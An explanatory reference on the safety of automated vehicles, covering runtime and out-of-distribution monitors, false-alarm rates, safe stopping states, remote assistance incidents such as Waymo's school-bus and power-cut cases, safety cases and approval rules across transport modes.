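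A false GPS position can affect several aircraft systems. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position over mountains can trigger a pull-up warning at cruising altitude. Some aircraft also use GPS to correct their inertial navigation, which estimates position from the aircraft's own movements. A spoofed signal may then corrupt this backup too, and the error can remain after the interference ends. Pilots can switch to radio beacons on the ground or ask controllers for headings, but they first have to realise that something is wrong.

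A crew that has heard ten false terrain warnings over flat country also has good reason to doubt the next one, which may be real. Parasuraman and Riley call this disuse. It is the opposite of overreliance, but both arise when warnings no longer correspond reliably to danger.

Trains are less exposed to false positions. Europe's standard train protection system locates them mainly by transponders between the rails and by sensors that measure distance travelled, often from the rotation of the wheels. Sliding is an unfamiliar condition for wheel sensors, because a sliding wheel turns too slowly for the distance the train covers. Low grip also made the automatic braking ineffective on icy rails at Shady Grove in 1996, the clearest official rail case of a change in conditions.

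## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and stopping safely

Automated vehicles need two kinds of check because simple instruments can detect only some unfamiliar conditions. A thermometer could have warned of ice on the rails at Shady Grove, but no simple instrument can detect that a ramp closure sign looks unlike those in a car's training data. Design-domain monitoring compares measurable conditions, such as location, visibility and speed, with the vehicle's operational design domain. Out-of-distribution detection scores how unusual the model's input is, or how unusual the model's internal values are as it processes that input.

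*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to explain why neither check can replace the other. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the rare sign from the few training images that contain it. A location check would keep the car out of China but would not help with the rare sign.

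### Checking the design domain

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, monitored software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The software is designed to work only within set limits, called its design domain. For example, the aircraft must be within three nautical miles of the runway, roll no more than 10 degrees, and fly in clear daylight without fog or rain.

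Engineers can verify such rules fairly easily, but a monitor can only check conditions it has data on. The test images came with the aircraft's position and angles but no weather data, so the monitor could not check for fog. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 original training images met the written domain's limits on position and angle, and the researchers removed the rest.

Engineers may also set the limits in the wrong place. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) finds the conditions in which an object detector was reliable and turns them into a readable design domain. This bases the limits on measured performance, but only for conditions in the dataset.

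A monitor can act before the vehicle reaches a limit. If a car needs 200 metres of visibility and visibility has fallen from 400 to 300 metres in the past minute, the car may reach its limit in another minute. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research that uses such warnings to restrict driving before performance becomes unsafe.

### Scoring an image step by step

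A second monitor in the runway study checks the image itself. It measures four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixels are). It fits a curve to the distribution of values for each property and sets limits that exclude the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1 per cent. In use, it measures the same properties in each new image and rejects the image if any is outside its limits.

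Suppose the brightness limits are 0.30 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A foggy image that scores 0.72 never reaches the runway detector. But the monitor also rejects some ordinary images. If each pair of limits excludes 1 per cent of them and the four properties vary independently, it rejects

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9 per cent.

It can also miss a dangerous change that barely affects the four numbers. A lorry parked on the runway covers few pixels, so the image would probably pass.

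A third monitor checks the detector's internal values. During training, it records the ranges of these values for correct detections, and it later rejects detections whose values fall outside those ranges.

The researchers tested all three on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the detector had not seen in training. By a strict standard, the detector made an error on 20.2 per cent of them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected although the detector was right | All images rejected |
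|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 23% | 15.9% | 20.5% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Internal values | 20% | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| All three together | 48% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

Together the monitors rejected 41 per cent of the images and caught almost half the errors, while rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41 per cent of them. The error rate among images that passed all three monitors was still 17.7 per cent. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection. The other two monitors check for unsuitable conditions rather than errors, and the detector processed many of the images they rejected correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

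They then altered the images artificially. In the densest fog, the image-property monitor caught 96 per cent of the detector's errors, but it did so by rejecting 95 per cent of all images, even though the detector was still right on 71 per cent of them. A medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 39 per cent, and the monitor caught only about 16 per cent of those errors.

### Ensembles, feature distance and conformal prediction

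More elaborate methods each depend on an assumption that unfamiliar conditions can break.

An **ensemble** is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same task. If five models give different answers about an object, the object is probably unfamiliar. This assumes that the models will make different mistakes on objects unlike those in their training data. Models trained on the same images may all give the same wrong answer. Running five models also takes about five times as much computing as running one.

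**Feature-distance methods** use the list of numbers, called features, that a model computes for an image on the way to its answer. If z is that list for a new image, μ is the average list for the training images and Σ describes how the features normally vary together, a common measure is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

A large d means that the image is far from the training data. The method assumes that unfamiliar objects produce unfamiliar features, but a model may have learned to ignore the details that make an object unusual. An obstacle's features can then be close to those of ordinary road.

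**Conformal prediction** uses past errors to set a safety margin. Suppose engineers set aside 999 runway images and measure how many pixels each predicted box must grow to contain the whole runway. If the 950th smallest measurement is 12 pixels, they enlarge every future box by 12 pixels. The box will then contain the runway at least 95 per cent of the time, provided that the new images are exchangeable with the 999, meaning that every ordering of the old and new images is equally likely.

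Fog breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer holds when it is most needed. Even when the condition holds, 95 per cent is only an average across all approaches. If a tenth of approaches are in rain, the box could contain the runway 99 per cent of the time in dry weather and 60 per cent in rain, and still meet the overall target.

### Results on roads, railways and water

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods for detecting unexpected objects, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, in lidar scans of roads. With each method set to catch 95 per cent of the lidar points on those objects, an ensemble wrongly flagged 58 per cent of ordinary points, while the researchers' own method wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent. The researchers trained their method partly on artificial obstacles made by raising patches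 of road surface in existing scans. The comparison did not include feature-distance or conformal methods.

A rate of 3.3 per cent still means 3,300 wrongly flagged points in a scan of 100,000. A vehicle has to respond to objects, so software groups the flagged points into objects. The results for objects were much weaker. The best method found about a quarter of the unfamiliar objects, and its scores imply that about 60 per cent of the objects it reported were false alarms.

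The evidence from other modes is thinner. *RailVQA* (2026) describes a test in which a train's object detector detected nothing in 20 successive images while a bicycle lay across the track. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, found the bicycle, but it had been instructed to ignore the detector and told that bicycles were among the obstacles the detector often misses. A single success also doesn't show how often the model would raise false alarms. At sea, *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) presents a method for predicting when a vessel's state will become unusual. Its accuracy varies with the vessel and the amount of noise in the data, and it has yet to be tested on industrial data.

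### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes with false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9 per cent.

Even if the detector caught every unfamiliar scene, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

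They could instead require three alarms in a row. If errors in successive images were independent, 87 per cent of these triple alarms would be real, and the detector would still catch 86 per cent of unfamiliar scenes. But successive images look similar, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two.

Design-domain monitoring can help by showing when unfamiliar scenes are more likely. If visibility drops and half of all scenes become unfamiliar, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms are real. A car could therefore respond more strongly to an alarm in fog than to one on a clear day.

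### From slowing down to stopping

When so few alarms are real, a car can't stop for each one, but it can usually slow down. Designers can arrange these responses in steps.

Slowing comes first because it gives the software more time and does little harm if the alarm is false. Slowing from 10 to 5 m/s cuts the 17.5-metre stopping distance calculated earlier to 5.6 metres. If the doubt persists, the software can rule out optional manoeuvres such as overtaking, but it should probably keep the ability to swerve. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in simulations of a T-junction, evasive steering avoided 81 per cent of collisions and cut the average remaining impact speed from 18.9 to 9.0 km/h, compared with emergency braking alone.

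Next, the vehicle can ask a person for help or hand over control. It has to stay safe while it waits, and the wait can be much longer on a ship than in a car. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could take more than 20 seconds. At 3 m/s (about 6 knots), a vessel travels 60 metres in 20 seconds.

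Their system fills the gap with a short manoeuvre. A fast monitor detects that a scene is unusual and calls a slower vision-language model, which chooses one of several short paths over open water or keeps the vessel where it is. An operator can override it with a joystick at any time. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds achieved most of the scene understanding of slower models. The team also ran the full sequence on the water. These results are promising for hazards such as a burning boat, which ordinary collision avoidance treats as another obstacle. However, 40 scenes are too few to establish a failure rate.

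The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has a non-mandatory code for autonomous cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026. The draft that Christensen and colleagues quote required a ship outside its operating limits to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator. The adopted text has a section on fallback states. According to da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the override for automated navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides.

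If none of this resolves the problem, the vehicle seeks a minimal risk condition, the stable state it adopts when it can't continue.

### What a safe state means in each mode

The safest available state differs between modes of transport. For a car, the minimal risk condition is usually a stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping without assessing the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk maneuver".

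| Situation | Problem with stopping there | Safer state, if the vehicle can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a live lane | Traffic behind may hit it | Stopped on the hard shoulder or off the road |
| Train in a tunnel | Passengers are hard to evacuate, especially in smoke | Stopped at a station or in the open |
| Aircraft in flight | It cannot stop | Stable flight with enough fuel, followed by a landing |
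| Ship in a channel | Wind and current move it, and it may block other ships | Holding position in open water, or anchored clear of the channel |

The right response also depends on the reason for the alarm. A train in a tunnel with a fire on board should normally try to get out, but a train with an obstacle ahead should brake at once. Signalling usually keeps other trains away from a stopped train, while a car stopped in a motorway lane has no such protection. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) explains that closed tracks have also made driverless metros possible since the 1970s.

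If an aircraft's runway detector seems unreliable, the aircraft can climb away and try again, perhaps with other guidance, but this is safe only while it has enough fuel. A ship loses steering as it slows down because its rudder needs water flowing past it, and holding position takes working thrusters that many cargo ships don't have.

### When stopping is the hazard

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected public accounts of driverless vehicles that stopped in harmful places. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in traffic lanes in San Francisco's North Beach. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a shooting that left three people dead and sent 14 to hospital. First responders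 had to steer the car away. The collection doesn't include mileage, so it can't be used to calculate how often such stops happen.

Stopping in a lane is most dangerous on motorways, where the difference in speed between the stopped car and other traffic is largest. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, say a person should urgently look for a way to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. But moving it can make things worse, because the remote connection may drop halfway, a faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to set off. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco was trying to pull over after a stop.

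The two fatal Tesla crashes of October 2025 also involved cars stopped in live freeway lanes with partial automation engaged. On 6 October, at about 9.25 p.m., a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry tried to avoid it but clipped its rear and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, the Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped. Popa reports that just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a Ford pickup hit another stopped 2020 Model 3, whose driver also died, on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

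In 2026 Electrek matched both crashes to Tesla's redacted reports to NHTSA, which give each car's speed as 0 mph. Neither Tesla nor the authorities have publicly explained why the cars stopped. Electrek suggests phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, or a medical emergency. Autopilot can also slow a car when a driver ignores its alerts. The drivers may even have stopped the cars themselves. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that the reports cover any use of the system within 30 seconds of impact. Braking to a stop from 65 mph at 4 m/s² takes just over seven seconds, so a driver could have turned the system off and stopped within that time. The crashes are therefore evidence that being stopped in a freeway lane is deadly, but not that the software stopped the cars.

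### How cautious a vehicle should be

Whether an alarm justifies a stop depends on how likely it is to be real and on where the vehicle would come to rest. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, H the danger of continuing when it is, and S the danger of stopping, then stopping is better when

p × H > S.

With p at 1.9 per cent, stopping is the safer choice only if continuing through a truly unfamiliar scene would be more than 50 times as dangerous as stopping. That could easily be true on a quiet street with an empty kerb, where a stopped car is in little danger. It is much less likely in the middle lane of a motorway at night, where the car would usually do better to slow moderately and move to the shoulder. If the alarm concerns a person directly ahead, however, the car should brake even in a motorway lane, because H is then very large.

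Needless stops also add up across a fleet. The monitor in the earlier example, with one false alarm in a million checks, would stop a car needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 360 needless stops a day. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would be unworkable without intermediate steps such as slowing down.

Kröger and Brettin suggest changing the design domain so that a car drives only where it can also stop at an acceptable risk. A car that handles motorway traffic well might then have to avoid a long bridge or a stretch of roadworks without a hard shoulder. This would make automated cars less useful at first, but planners could check a map for stopping places before the journey instead of leaving the decision until the car is in a live lane.

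## Remote assistants who answer when the vehicle is unsure

When a driverless car stops for something it can't interpret, most operators let it send a question to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who can answer it or suggest a path. That person then shares in the decision while seeing the street through a video link, often for only a few seconds.

### Driving, assisting and monitoring

Remote work on automated vehicles differs in what the person may command and whether the vehicle can refuse.

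| Type | What the person may do | Whether the vehicle can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steer, accelerate and brake over a network | Only within built-in limits, such as a maximum speed |
| Remote assistance | Answer a question, approve a plan or suggest a path | Yes, the software decides whether and how to act |
| Remote monitoring | Watch the vehicle's status and call for help | There is no command to refuse |

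Most American companies say they offer only assistance. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff can advise Aurora's driverless lorries but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them. Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply to the same inquiry, an operator can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h) with the steering at a fixed angle, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

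Delay matters most for remote driving. If video and commands each take 0.3 seconds to arrive, a car moving at 10 mph travels 2.7 metres between filming an obstacle and receiving the command to brake, even if the operator reacts instantly.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a delivery lorry blocks a driverless taxi's lane. The taxi stops and sends a request, and the operator's system assigns the request to an assistant trained for that kind of question. She sees the question, video from the taxi's cameras and perhaps a proposed plan. She approves the plan or draws another path around the lorry. The taxi's software checks the path against current sensor data, then follows it, waits or rejects it.

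The car's final check is necessary because the street changes while the remote assistant is deciding. If the video takes 0.25 seconds to reach her, she takes five seconds to answer, and her answer takes 0.25 seconds to return, a cyclist riding at 5 m/s will have moved more than 27 metres. Waymo's reply describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

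Assistants also deal with the aftermath of crashes. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped cars in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

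### The wrong answer in Austin

Eleven days earlier, another assistant at the same Michigan location had given a car a wrong answer. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

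Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. This happened eight weeks after Waymo had finished its first software fix for school buses.

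The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not published a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The public account doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No" or describe what the video showed.

Waymo says its software refuses unsafe path suggestions, but the assistant in Austin gave the car information about the bus's signals, not a path. One word could therefore let the car proceed. The traffic rule required it to wait only if the signals were active, and it relied on the assistant to judge whether they were. With no vehicle or child in its path, the car may have had no immediate collision risk to detect. A collision check can work perfectly and still miss this kind of error.

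A second check could have used the car's own view of the lights and stop arms. Suppose the car's images gave a 90 per cent probability that the signals were active, and assistants get 2 per cent of such questions wrong. If the two sources err independently, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16 per cent.

That probability is far too high to justify driving past children. The car could have waited for the arms to fold, or asked a second assistant. If the second assistant also answered "No", and their errors were independent of the first assistant's, the probability would fall to about 0.4 per cent. But two people looking at the same unclear image would often make the same mistake, so a new image or another camera would help more than a second opinion alone.

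The prompt also combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking them separately would let the software compare each answer with what it detected. Koopman mentions another source of information, online apps that track school buses. An app could confirm that a bus was on the street, but not whether its stop arms were out.

### What companies told the Senate inquiry

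On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance. The resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), comes from his office, not a Senate committee. The table combines the report's figures with the companies' replies. Delay in the table means the time a signal takes to travel one way, excluding the time a person needs to answer.

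| Company | Location of remote staff | Remote driving | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
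| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 ms |

Markey's office criticised Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo replied that these assistants learn the road rules of the places they serve, and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. It also argued that network quality matters more than distance. The longer delay from abroad, which the office also raised, adds 0.1 seconds each way to an exchange that takes several seconds. Overseas staffing can't explain the Austin error, because that assistant was in Michigan. Knowledge of local traffic rules is the more serious concern, and the companies have published no error rates that would show whether location affects it.

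Training and working hours vary too. Motional trains its assistants for about 60 days. Waymo certifies them separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months, and suspends their certification after a mistake until they retrain. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's programme followed an industry guide to best practice. Such an audit can confirm that a company trains its assistants as it claims, but it doesn't measure how often the assistants answer wrongly.

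All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said that raw counts mean little, partly because its cars resolve most questions themselves. Motional disclosed only proportions. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026, but this doesn't show whether the total number fell. On 31 March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing legislation on the location and qualifications of remote staff, delays and reporting.

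Without request rates, nobody outside a company can calculate whether it has enough staff for a bad day.

### How a fleet runs out of assistants

The average number of busy assistants is

N × r × t,

where N is the number of cars, r is how often each one asks and t is how long an answer takes. For an invented fleet of 3,000 cars and answers that take 30 seconds, the results are as follows.

| Each car asks once every | Assistants busy on average |
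|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12.5 |
| 21 minutes | 70 |
| 6 minutes | 250 |

At the lowest rate, 20 assistants would be plenty if the cars ask independently, because more than 20 questions would need attention at once less than 2 per cent of the time. In a power cut or a flood, the questions would not be independent, because many cars meet the same problem together.

With 70 assistants and a question from every car every six minutes, a long queue forms. The assistants can answer 140 questions a minute, so 3,000 cars take more than 21 minutes to get one answer each. If a car drives for five and a half minutes between an answer and its next question, it waits about 15 minutes each time. More than 2,000 cars would be standing still at any moment, even with every assistant working at full speed.

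Waymo told Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. The real service differs from the example because many questions don't need a human answer and each assistant can handle only certain types of question. But a shortage of this kind had already occurred in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes they send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

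In a later filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) said the surge began at about 5 p.m., roughly five hours after the first signals failed. It suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

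If all 829 cars had been there at once, each had asked for help once a minute, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, about 415 assistants would have been busy at any given time. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars made or how long they waited.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which was meant to help with stuck cars, and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

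The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., when Waymo had stopped taking passengers but still had cars on the streets. The city cautions that its staff recorded only some of the incidents, and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city's records show at least four such incidents.

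Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Many of the cars could recognise a dark signal but were waiting for permission to act. Some also blocked each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants handle each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and more assistants would not help a car that can't reach them.

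Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This shortens the queue by removing a human check, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle dark junctions alone. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Under a California law, companies have until 1 July 2026 to start connecting emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds.

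### Control centres for trains and ships

Comparable figures for trains and ships are scarce. The remote drivers in the 2025 Dutch trial looked after only one train, so the trial can't show how many trains one person could safely handle.

Navigators who assist ships from shore may need much longer than 30 seconds to understand a situation. Suppose a centre supports 40 ships, and each needs 15 minutes of help every ten hours. On average, only one navigator is busy. If fog then causes ten ships to call within the same few minutes, the centre needs ten navigators at once. It would have to staff for such days, because a ship waiting for an answer may keep drifting.

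## Approval, software changes and the overall safety record

Any authority that approves a remotely assisted ship or taxi has to assume that enough people will be on duty to respond when it needs assistance. The operator can make that assumption false by adding vehicles or cutting a shift, without changing any software. Regulators increasingly address such dependencies by asking for a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions.

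### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, for example that a ferry will fail to avoid another boat less than once in four years. It then gives evidence, which might be test results, logs or a mathematical analysis, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument always relies on assumptions.

The harbour ferry from the start of this reference could have a safety case. Suppose the town now confines it to its crossing, keeps it in port in fog and no longer lets the attendant sell tickets. Each day the ferry meets two boats that it has to avoid. The detector misses three in 1,000, as in the summer trials, and the attendant catches nine out of ten misses. The number of boats the ferry fails to avoid each day is then

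2 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0006,

or one in about four and a half years.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would make it lapse |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry meets two boats a day | Traffic counts from one summer | The rowing club moves to the crossing |
| The detector misses 3 in 1,000 | Trials with 1,000 boats in clear weather | A new camera or a retrained model |
| The attendant catches 9 misses in 10 | Drills with planted failures | The attendant goes back to selling tickets |
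| The ferry stays in port in fog | Tests of a visibility sensor | A manager relaxes the limit to keep to the timetable |

If the attendant stops watching, the interval falls to about 167 days. The claim is then false, even though every test result in the file is still accurate. The town therefore has to list its assumptions and keep checking them while the ferry is in service. For the same reason, MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a British group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, covers operation, maintenance and decommissioning as well as development.

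For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults and ISO 21448 covers the limits of systems that work as intended. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers these two standards insufficient from Level 3 upwards and adds UL 4600, a standard for safety cases that cover the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer usually writes it and chooses the evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A reviewer who tries to disprove the claims gives some protection against this, as do data from service, which the manufacturer can't select in advance.

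### After an update, a new permission or a new city

Operators of automated vehicles may change the software every few weeks, and each change can undermine a different part of the safety case.

| Change | What the operator has to reconsider | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Error rates in each type of situation, other software that uses the model's output, monitor thresholds set for the old model | Tests of the brakes and the recorder |
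| New permission | The worst action now possible, who else could trigger it, whether anyone can stop it in time | Tests of perception |
| Larger service area | How common each situation is, local signs and rules, stopping places, network coverage, number of remote assistants | Hardware tests, and results for situations that are the same in both places |

Retraining is the hardest of these to contain, because it adjusts numbers throughout the model. A new version can be better on average but worse in one situation. The school bus fault that followed Waymo's prediction update showed that testing the model alone isn't enough.

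A new permission mainly increases the harm a mistake can do. Boeing roughly quadrupled the limit on each MCAS command at low speed but kept the hazard rating it had given the smaller limit.

Frequent updates also make a long safety record harder to interpret. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version covers 24 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the 3/n bound on that version's death rate is 125 per billion miles, about ten times the American average. A record of hundreds of millions of miles is therefore mostly evidence of how well a company builds and checks its software, and weaker evidence of how safe the current version is.

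Someone also has to decide which changes need a new review. UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. EU Regulation 402/2013 sets a more explicit test for Europe's main-line railways. The company proposing a change considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether staff could monitor and reverse it. It must also take into account recent changes that it judged too small to matter on their own. If the combined change is significant, the company must follow a formal risk assessment process, and an independent body checks its work. The rule about small changes would suit driving software, because many minor updates can add up to a different system.

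### Approval rules in December 2026

| Mode | Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | UN Regulation 185 | Adopted by the UN forum on 24 June 2026, open to objections until 30 January 2027 | Not yet, then in countries that apply it |
| Road | UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted the same day | No, a template for national law |
| Road, EU | Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Yes |
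| Air, EU | EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | No |
| Air, US | FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published | No |
| Sea | IMO code for autonomous ships | In effect since 1 July 2026 | No |
| Rail, EU | Regulation 402/2013 | In force | Yes |
| Rail, EU | EN 50126 and EN 50129 | Published standards | Mainly through approvals and contracts |

**For road vehicles**, Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, applied by the EU, Japan and South Korea, whose participating countries recognise each other's approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada, and under which each country decides separately how to implement it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that entry into force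 was likely in about a month. But the objection period in the United Nations treaty notice is still running, so no manufacturer can have an approval under Regulation 185 yet.

Both texts require a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the driving system's life. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, monitor its vehicles in service and report significant safety events. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely on these requirements more than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that they set no single performance figure. This approach makes sense because a driving system can meet endless combinations of traffic, weather and road layout, and because manufacturers can't simply train for a known test. But two authorities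 could judge the same safety case differently, and under the 1958 treaty the other countries would have to accept the more lenient authority's approval.

The UN rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to obey traffic law. They do not cover partial automation such as BlueCruise. A second phase of work will produce final draft amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

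The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). China has based a more detailed national regulation on the UN draft. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft and explained that a country that cannot adopt the resulting regulation must give its reasons in writing. On 31 July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, and the public can comment until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

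**In aviation**, ordinary airworthiness rules are binding, but specific rules for machine learning are still proposals. EASA's proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and apply to models that learn from data with or without labelled answers. Unmanned Airspace reports that generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, will be covered later, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. In September, EASA (2026) still described the first text as a proposed amendment.

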